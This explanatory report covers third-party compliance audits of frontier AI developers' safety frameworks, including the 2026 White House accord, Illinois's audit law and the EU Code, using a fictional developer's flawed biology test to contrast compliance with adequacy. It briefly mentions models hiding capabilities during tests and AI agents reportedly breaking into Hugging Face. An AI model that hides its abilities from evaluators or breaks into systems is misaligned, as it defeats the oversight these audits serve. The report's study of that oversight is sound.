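# Third-Party Audits of Whether Frontier AI Developers Follow Their Safety Frameworks

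## What is a safety framework, and why have outsiders check that it is followed?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks the company tests for, what level of danger prompts it to act, and what safeguards it then applies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists seven names for these documents, including Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" and OpenAI's "preparedness framework".

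People outside a company can seldom judge whether it follows its safety framework. The proposed solution is a compliance audit, in which an independent outsider regularly checks whether the developer did what it committed to do. Interest in outside auditors has grown fast. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that leading US developers had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

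### What a framework contains

Frameworks start from a list of dangers. METR found that the three most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, but the lists vary by company. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Cohere concentrates on more immediate problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs. An auditor who checks compliance has to accept the company's list.

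For each danger, most companies set a capability threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do before the company must act. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without human help. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the company runs model evaluations, which are tests of what the model can or tends to do. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested it on automating the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark.

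Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this structure an "if-then commitment". Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's restrictions. Others limit what users can do with the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include limits on use, and eleven include security for the weights. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

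For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development, whatever the plans for release.

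A framework also specifies who makes decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to its chief scientist, while Naver leaves it to the board or the board's risk committee. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" the power to approve the company's risk assessments and the release plans that depend on them. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models already impose much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must also approve.

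Finally, a framework includes rules for changing it, and a developer that follows them can stay in compliance by rewriting a commitment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text with a log of differences on or before the day it takes effect. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an auditor reviewing that year would first have to establish which text applied on the day of each decision. Some of the changes were large. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as the research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from more ambitious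 recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, eWeek reported. Since May it has had a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which describes how OpenAI's practices fit California and EU legal requirements. An auditor would need to know which of the two documents to check OpenAI against.

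### Who knows whether the company followed it

Larkfield, a fictional developer, makes 12 releases a year. Its framework has three requirements. Staff must run a biological-risk test before each release, Larkfield must apply a set of named safeguards to any model that crosses the test's threshold, and a named officer must sign off every release. That makes 12 tests and 12 signatures a year, plus the safeguards for each model that crosses the threshold.

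Suppose the final model is late for one release, so the team tests a version from two weeks earlier, and the officer signs based on that result. The engineers who ran the test know this, but the officer may not. Everyone else reads in the release notes that Larkfield tested for biological risk, and cannot tell that this release was handled differently from the other eleven.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information asymmetry between the people who implement a safety framework and almost everyone else. Those with less information include customers, governments, rival developers and the public, but also the developer's own senior managers, directors and employees who work on other projects.

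Under its rules, Anthropic shares a good deal of information, but less of it reaches people further from the work. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version of its Risk Reports, the periodic assessments of how dangerous its models are. Staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version, and the public may get one with more removed. The board is told every quarter about staff reports of possible noncompliance, but directors would not learn through these updates of a lapse that nobody noticed or chose to report.

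Outsiders see much less than the company does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Companies sometimes did not name the evaluators they had used. The evaluators looked mainly at models and paid little attention to how the company managed risk. Governments are not much better placed, since the companies hold much of the expertise as well as the evidence. California's frontier AI law reflects this, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). It relies on companies to design their own risk practices and gives public bodies powers to verify what the companies claim.

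### What makes a check an audit

An audit involves an auditor, an auditee (the company being examined), and the people who rely on the result without having seen the evidence. The audit is done for this last group. If Larkfield's release team hires a consultant for private advice, the advice may be excellent, but it gives no one else grounds for confidence. An audit is meant to provide those grounds, and the justified confidence it produces is usually called assurance.

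Writers differ on what counts as an "audit". Homewood and colleagues call a voluntary check a "compliance review" and associate "compliance audit" with legal obligations, more formal procedures and a higher level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for both, and define it broadly as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Their audits would check the company's practices against outside standards as well as its own promises.

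Compliance audits and model evaluations are easy to confuse because outsiders do both and both concern safety. An evaluator asks whether Larkfield's model can help a novice make a pathogen. A compliance auditor asks whether Larkfield ran its test on the right version before the release, what it did with the result, and who signed. The two can reach different conclusions, since the model may be harmless even though the company skipped the test, or dangerous even though the company carried out every step of a weak framework.

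The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, limits its report on third-party assessments to evaluations and expressly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance. The report describes outsiders who confirm a developer's tests, try different methods of their own, or contribute expertise the developer lacks. This work partly overlaps with compliance auditing, since one confirmatory task is to check whether a developer's evaluations match its internal requirements. But an assessor who does only this has not examined the sign-off or checked whether the safeguards went live.

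In an internal audit, a company's own employees can examine the same records, often with better access and more background knowledge, but they answer to the company they are examining. Anthropic plans both regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy and a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept its main procedural commitments.

A government inspector, by contrast, is independent of the company but works for the state, usually with legal powers to enter premises, demand documents and impose penalties. An auditor normally gets access by contract and reports a conclusion rather than imposing a penalty, even where a law requires the company to hire one. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release, but this is model evaluation and doesn't check whether the developer followed its framework.

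### The case for outside checks

Homewood and colleagues claim three benefits, the most direct being that companies would comply better with their frameworks. They cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and they note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. At Larkfield, the engineer who tested the wrong version might be relieved to have someone to tell. This benefit is plausible, but none of the studies measured how audits affect a frontier AI developer. The same paper also notes that staff might keep quiet because of fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements, or pay that depends on the company's success.

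Audits can also give assurance to outsiders, perhaps most interestingly to a developer's competitors. Some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define the risk they will accept partly by what rivals have already released. Anthropic has gone further by attaching commitments to its policy that depend on what other developers do, though it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. If each company could see credible evidence that the others were keeping to their safeguards, it would have less reason to cut its own. This would work only if most of the leading developers took part. Brundage and colleagues warn that otherwise the responsible developers bear the cost of auditing while the least responsible go unexamined.

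Audits could also benefit boards and staff. Directors who now depend on management's account would get a detailed report from the auditor, and employees could read a lightly redacted version under a non-disclosure agreement. This seems the least speculative of the three benefits, since a board that can delay a release could use the information immediately. An outside report also addresses a conflict of interest that Brundage and colleagues stress. The company that judges whether a model is safe enough also wants to release it, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a deadline.

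Homewood and colleagues weigh these gains against the risk of leaks, the fees and staff time required, and the possibility of a wrong result. If a reviewer clears a company that has broken its commitments, everyone becomes more confident in the company without being any safer. Homewood and colleagues think practices from established auditing fields can reduce all of these problems, though not remove them.

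Outsiders could check more for themselves if companies published more. Larkfield, for example, could easily post the date of every biological test and the officer's signature. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers should disclose more than they do, but that disclosure alone is not enough, for two reasons. First, some of the important details are rightly confidential. A full account of how a company thinks someone might build a weapon with its model, or of how its filters work, would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Second, much of the rest takes an expert to understand. A published score means little to someone who does not know under what conditions the company ran the test, or whether the result applies to the model in actual use.

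For the late model, Larkfield's published date and signature would both be genuine. Only someone who could compare the test log with the released version would find the mismatch.

A growing share of the evidence will probably be confidential. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where the public cannot test them, and that more capable models may hide what they can do during a test. Anthropic's policy already requires external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits something an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. At least one external reviewer must then receive a nearly complete copy and comment publicly on whether the omissions were reasonable.

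## What have developers promised and lawmakers required?

Most frontier developers promise little about outside audits in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on how firmly they committed to outside audits. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% and Anthropic 75%, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. Since then, six companies have signed a White House accord that provides for an outside auditor, and Illinois has passed the first US law that requires one. Neither requires any developer to complete an audit before 2028.

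### What the frameworks promise

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, did the scoring. Its researchers adapted 65 criteria, including one on external audit, from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored all the criteria on governance, and two others then reviewed the scores for consistency between companies. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one. Increasingly detailed treatments got 75%, 90% or 100%, and a firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

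| Company | Score | What its framework offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance with the framework |
| Anthropic | 75% | A third-party compliance review about once a year, limited to procedure |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside validation of security controls and outside stress tests of safeguards |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems and to make its models misbehave |
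| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 10% each | Possible use of outside expertise |
| Microsoft | 10% | A remark on the value of learning from external review |

These percentages rate different kinds of checks on one scale. Among the companies in the table, only G42 and Anthropic promised a compliance audit. OpenAI's 50% reflects checks on its security and safeguards, which a company could pass even in a year when it skipped a required sign-off. For someone who wants to know whether a company followed its framework, the step from 50% to 75% is therefore larger than it looks.

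G42's first place also calls for some caution, because SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. G42 is also not one of the five companies that the researchers treat as leaders in model capability. The researchers suggest that companies outside that group may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Anthropic's narrower promise may matter more in practice, since its models are among the most capable.

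The researchers scored only what the frameworks contained, and companies do not always follow them. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, for example, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company may also do more than it publishes. The researchers concede that they cannot tell these cases apart without independent auditing. They also could not judge the quality of a promised audit, because a company could earn a high score and then choose an auditor with too little expertise or independence.

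All twelve companies scored 0% on a related criterion because none had committed to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A promise to hire an auditor is much less useful if the company can rewrite the auditor's findings.

Some developers have changed their safety frameworks. In its February 2025 version, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August 2025 version instead says xAI "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. The 10% figure reflects the August version.

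Anthropic's 75% applies to its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new policy keeps the promise of a yearly procedural review. It also requires Anthropic to obtain a public outside review of certain Risk Reports, whereas in the 2025 policy the company promised only to seek input from outside experts when assessing its models' capabilities and safeguards.

But the new policy also dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. A clean audit result in 2026 would therefore cover less than one in 2025, because the auditor could no longer check whether Anthropic paused when its policy required it to. The SaferAI researchers do credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length in public, and contrast this with unexplained revisions elsewhere.

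### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page accord on AI safety. The executives were the chief executives of the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All six companies were among the twelve in SaferAI's study, and the other six, including Microsoft, Amazon and G42, did not sign.

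The accord commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
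- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

This goes well beyond what Google, Meta and xAI offered in their frameworks in 2025. It resembles how large companies already organise financial controls, with managers, internal auditors, external auditors and a board committee checking one another.

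The wording leaves much unspecified, however. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms almost in full. They call for an "auditor or evaluator", although auditors and evaluators do different work. That auditor or evaluator would check whether controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intends. The terms do not make the published safety framework the standard, so a company could depart from its framework and still pass this check if its internal controls had changed as well.

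At the fictional Larkfield, the team ran the pre-release test on an older version of the model. An auditor who treated the test as a control would discover this from the test log, but an evaluator hired to test the finished model for dangerous abilities would probably never open the log. Either engagement appears to satisfy the accord.

According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The newspaper relied on company emails, which a compliance auditor could ask to see but an evaluator would rarely need.

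The accord is voluntary. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement and describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The signatories accepted that turning the four steps into law over time may make sense, and Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

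Experts disagreed about the accord's value. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The article also reports that the companies were already taking some of the listed steps or had promised them before.

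The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some in early December, after the six companies met with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

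Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with one. The auditors also arrive a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against, which is a little awkward. This could be useful if they help make the standards specific enough to check, but they would then be auditing companies against standards they had helped write.

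The published terms also direct the auditor's findings to the board committee and don't require anyone to make them public. According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but both groups would have to take the company's word for what the auditor found.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

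A senator filed the bill in January 2025, and it stalled that April. In May 2026, the Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill 52 to 5 on the same day. The House approved it 110 to 0 less than a week later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists sponsors from both parties.

The act applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nearly four months at full speed to do that many. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the heaviest duties, including the audit, apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual gross revenue exceeds $500 million. A small laboratory would therefore be exempt from the audit even if its model were very powerful and dangerous.

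The Illinois bill requires large developers to create, publish and implement a safety framework and update it every year. The bill text defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". According to LegiScan, it must cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, the use of third-party evaluators, and the dangers of models that the company uses only internally. The requirement to implement the framework matters for audits because a developer that published one but didn't follow it would break the law.

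The act's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party a model mainly to evaluate it. The act requires a transparency report before deployment, so this exception lets a company bring in outside testers without publishing one first.

The auditor examines the developer's compliance, though law firms have described the audits inconsistently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models", while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them compliance audits. The second description fits the act better because the auditor has to reach a conclusion about a company's conduct.

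It is still not certain which document the auditor would hold the company to. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI also has a second document written around legal requirements. If a company designates the legal document as its framework under the Illinois act, the audit may not cover its better-known voluntary policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* judged the scaling policy of the time more comprehensive than Anthropic's compliance framework, so the mandatory audit could cover the less comprehensive document.

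Under the Illinois act, the developer hires the auditor, subject to rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and payment, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. The act also sets terms for the auditor's access and for how long the developer must keep the results. These rules go further than the White House accord, which calls for an "independent" auditor without defining independence.

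The developer must publish the results within 30 days. This is probably the largest practical difference from the accord, because customers, rivals and journalists can read them. But the act also amends the state's freedom of information law so that the public cannot use records requests to obtain certain material that companies submit.

The attorney general enforces the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those maximums equal 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A published finding of noncompliance might well cost a company more than the fine. Members of the public cannot sue under the act, but it protects employees who report violations.

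The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when its disclosure filings and whistleblower protections begin, but its framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Accounts of the start date differ because of these two stages. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before its duties begin. If Larkfield first met the definition on 1 June 2028, its audit duty would begin on 30 August.

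Illinois's framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so the first auditors may be reviewing frameworks that have been in effect under Illinois law for only a short time. They will have more to examine at companies that already publish a framework under California law.

Only Illinois requires the audit, but its effects could be national. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the Illinois, California and New York laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. An audit of how a company tests and releases those models would be hard to limit to Illinois. Congress could still override the requirement. It has already tried to override state AI laws, and it has time to try again because developers do not have to comply with the audit requirement until 2028.

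### California and New York left the audit out

The three state laws are otherwise very similar. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also require large developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents, but neither requires an independent compliance audit.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and to state in their transparency reports how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that uses no third parties can comply by saying so.

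SB 53 also makes a company's own framework enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If Larkfield were subject to the law, its late model might be one. But the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to compare the test log with the release, so the state would most likely hear of the lapse from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report such lapses, which can help bring to light some of what an audit would find in Illinois, but only if someone notices the problem and is willing to report it.

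The most ambitious earlier attempt to require audits was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and from 2026 it would have required their developers to hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor would have assessed the steps the developer took to comply, identified any failures, examined the company's internal controls and signed a certification of the results. The developer would then have published a redacted report and sent a copy to the attorney general.

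Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by their cost and computing power, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He did not reject audits themselves, so the veto is weak evidence about whether they were politically possible.

Wiener returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 53, which had lighter requirements. In July, the bill still required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them before passing it in September. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that supporters also sought an audit requirement in New York, and that neither state's final law included one. In both states, legislators settled for transparency requirements without verification to get a law passed.

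Illinois's success a year later is harder to explain. By then, two large states had settled the definitions and reporting duties, so Illinois could add an audit to a familiar model. MultiState reports that OpenAI had endorsed the shared state approach as the basis for a national standard, under the name "reverse federalism". The long delay before the first audit may also have made the duty easier to accept, since it gives auditors and standards time to develop. Other bills, such as California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Virginia's HB 797, deal with who may do the checking.

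The law firm Cooley sees the Illinois act as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which laws require verification as well as disclosure. It compares the act with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which already requires outside audits of the largest online platforms.

### The European Code asks for outside tests of models

The EU regulates the most capable AI models through its AI Act. Developers can show they meet the act's requirements by signing a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. Most of the leading US developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

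That chapter requires a good deal of external review, nearly all of it directed at models. Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks. It is exempt if the model is similar to another that it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and in earnest for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. Signatories' reports to the AI Office on each model must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers.

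The Code relies on each company to check whether it follows its own framework. A signatory has to assess its adherence at least once a year and record any departures from the framework, with the reasons for them. At Larkfield, the same organisation that let the older version through would do the assessment. If the engineers had told nobody, the assessment would probably record full adherence.

A European developer can thus satisfy the Code without hiring a compliance auditor. The Code mentions that external assurance may support a company's internal oversight, but lets the company decide when it is appropriate. Under the Code, however, a public body, the AI Office, has the company's framework and the legal authority to ask questions, which neither the White House accord nor a developer's voluntary promise provides. The AI Office could start with a company's own record of its departures from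 the framework, but would have to look further to find those the company missed.

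## Should an audit ask whether the framework was followed or whether it is good enough?

A developer can keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model, because the promises may be too weak. A compliance auditor checks only whether the company kept them. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks the company's models pose. Some problems fall between the two, such as when a company runs a required safety test on time but the test is useless.

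### One test and three results

Accountants who examine a company's internal controls (specific, checkable steps such as a required signature) have terms for these differences. A control exists if the company has put it in place. It is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when staff carry it out as written. It operates effectively if competent staff carry it out every time throughout the audit period. A badly designed control won't achieve its purpose even if staff carry it out faithfully.

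Homewood and colleagues give a sample checklist for one objective, keeping a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. They divide the objective into five controls and mark each as implemented or not. One control is that the company has named two staff members to monitor the safety case. Marking this control as implemented shows that the monitors exist, but not that they would notice a problem.

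Anthropic used the accountants' terms in its May 2025 policy, but only for security. For models that needed its stricter security standard, the company had to plan audits of the "design and implementation" of its security programme, including checks on a sample of controls for "operating effectiveness". The yearly outside review of the whole policy covered only procedure.

The fictional Larkfield had a control in place, but it failed to operate on one release out of twelve, when the company tested an outdated version of its model. Suppose the company fixes this, and the next year the team tests the right version before all twelve releases and the officer reads each result before signing.

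The test has 100 questions about pathogens. One group of novices answers them with a search engine, and another with a search engine and the model. The model crosses Larkfield's threshold if access to it raises the average score by at least 20 points.

The quiz is too easy. Novices with only a search engine already average 90 out of 100, so a model can raise the average by at most 10 points. No model can cross the threshold, even one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, so Larkfield never has to apply its safeguards.

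| The auditor's question | What the auditor finds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did staff carry out each step? | Twelve tests of the right versions, twelve signatures, no safeguards due | Pass |
| Did each step work? | A test that can show a gain of at most 10 points, with a threshold of 20 | Fail |
| Would the whole framework keep risk acceptable? | No working test for biological risk and no test at all for cyberattacks | Fail |

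Larkfield could write harder questions, so that novices without the model average 30. The test could then detect a dangerous model, but an adequacy reviewer might still fail the framework for ignoring cyberattacks. Even a company with a sound test for every danger could fail, because components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat window and still enable harm as part of an agent that uses many tools over a long task.

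Larkfield's mistake is realistic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a "methodology review", in which outsiders look for tests that are too easy to provide warning, or so hard that they miss risks the model already poses. One of its examples is a biological weapons test that may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. The report also describes replication, in which outsiders rerun the developer's test. Replication would not catch Larkfield's mistake, because a second run of its quiz would give much the same reassuring score.

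### The case for checking compliance only

A compliance auditor can use criteria that the company wrote itself. Larkfield's framework requires an officer to sign before each release, so the company has little basis to object when an auditor expects a signature. People who disagree about how dangerous the model is can still agree on whether the officer signed. The Illinois act also mandates an audit of compliance.

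Homewood and colleagues propose auditing only compliance, but they don't argue against adequacy reviews. They leave that subject to a forthcoming paper led by John Lidiard, one of their co-authors.

A reviewer judging whether a framework is good enough needs a standard from outside the framework, and the field has not agreed on one. According to Brundage and colleagues, no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is both universally accepted and detailed enough. The Frontier Model Forum reports a similar problem with model evaluations, where assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Two competent reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same framework, and a company could hire whichever one it expected to be more lenient.

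Compliance auditors can also avoid judgements about risk on which experts disagree. Anthropic (2026) reported that these judgements have become harder in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. An outside auditor with less time and less access would probably not do better, and a confident finding of "adequate" could mislead people.

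These are good reasons for modesty in judging whether a framework is good enough, but they apply to some faults more than others. A reviewer does not need an agreed theory of biological risk to see that a score of 90 cannot rise by 20 points on a scale that ends at 100, and could report that today without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Partial standards also exist. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, requires signatories to define measurable risk levels and justify why those levels keep risk acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainties, including the chance that a test fails to reveal everything a model can do. Larkfield's quiz would not meet these requirements because its threshold leaves no margin and is impossible to reach.

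A compliance auditor cannot always avoid judgement, because a framework may contain promises about quality. Anthropic's 2025 policy required tests that give "strong evidence" that a model lacks dangerous skills, and a "compelling case" that the company had identified the most likely and consequential threats. An auditor who checked those promises in full would have to decide whether the evidence was strong and the case compelling. Anthropic limited its outside review to procedure, so the reviewer could confirm that staff wrote the required report and sent it to the chief executive without judging whether the report was any good. That limit keeps the review manageable, but it leaves out some of the promises that matter most for safety.

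### A weak framework is easy to follow

A company that makes three easy promises and keeps them all would get a clean compliance report, while one that keeps thirty-eight of forty demanding promises would not, although the second may well be much safer. Anyone who used the reports to choose between the two would probably choose badly.

A developer could follow its framework fully even if the framework is weak, and current frameworks score poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve of them against the standards of older high-risk industries. The best scored 34% overall, and the median was 18%.

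Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that subjective commitments can set a low bar for certifying a company as safe, and that a review can turn into box-ticking if the commitments are vague enough to cover a wide range of conduct. They cite OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in which the company called its risk thresholds "speculative" and said it would keep refining them. An auditor would struggle to establish whether a model had crossed such a threshold, and therefore whether OpenAI had to apply any safeguards.

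Defenders of compliance audits can reply that a clean report on a weak framework is still accurate and useful, as long as readers understand what the auditor checked. Larkfield's customers would at least learn that the company does what it writes down. But readers may take "followed its framework" to mean "is safe", and a company has a strong incentive not to correct them.

### Could audits make frameworks weaker?

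Once auditors start checking a framework, a company can fail on any precise promise in it. The company can reduce that risk by writing vaguer promises or by promising less. Larkfield might replace "staff will test the final version before release" with "staff will assess biological risk as appropriate". Testing the outdated version would then no longer be a clear breach. Larkfield could also drop the promise and get a clean report the following year without changing anything it does.

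The best evidence for this incentive comes from a related problem at Anthropic. Its old policy attached very burdensome safeguards, or even a pause, to its higher capability thresholds. According to GovAI, the company later argued that this gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. When Anthropic replaced the policy, it wrote that it could have defined its future safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Other developers can see that option too, if one known for its attention to safety did.

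In October 2024, Anthropic removed some specific numbers from its testing rules, according to its changelog. The old rules required the company to use 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold safety buffer. The new rules required testers to match the effort of likely attackers and to estimate informally how much a model might still improve. An auditor could have checked the old numbers against the company's records, but would need expert judgement to apply the new rules.

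In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards for the first time and narrowed the security standard that applied to them. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the company had to defend against. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process model weights. An auditor using the new text would not count weak protection against such employees as a breach.

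None of this proves that audits weaken frameworks. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes. It had found that specific testing methods soon went out of date, and judged that the threats in question did not call for protection against those insiders. No US law required a compliance audit at the time. The incentive is plausible, but nobody can measure its strength until several developers have been audited repeatedly.

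Companies can also have legitimate reasons for vague wording. Homewood and colleagues warn that overly rigid controls could make it harder for a company to respond to new risks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 revision, accepted that exact safeguards are hard to specify in advance. It argued that the company's procedures therefore mattered much more, and criticised them for amounting to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It said a more ambitious approach would include strong third-party auditing. Outside checks are thus more valuable when commitments are flexible, but also harder to carry out.

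One of the two remedies Homewood and colleagues suggest for vagueness is to turn optional clauses into if-then commitments. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said that it "may" consult outside experts before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It could instead have specified when it would consult them. With a harder quiz, Larkfield might write that if a model raises scores by 15 points or more, two outside biologists will review the result before the officer signs. An auditor can easily check whether that review took place, and the biologists can still use their judgement.

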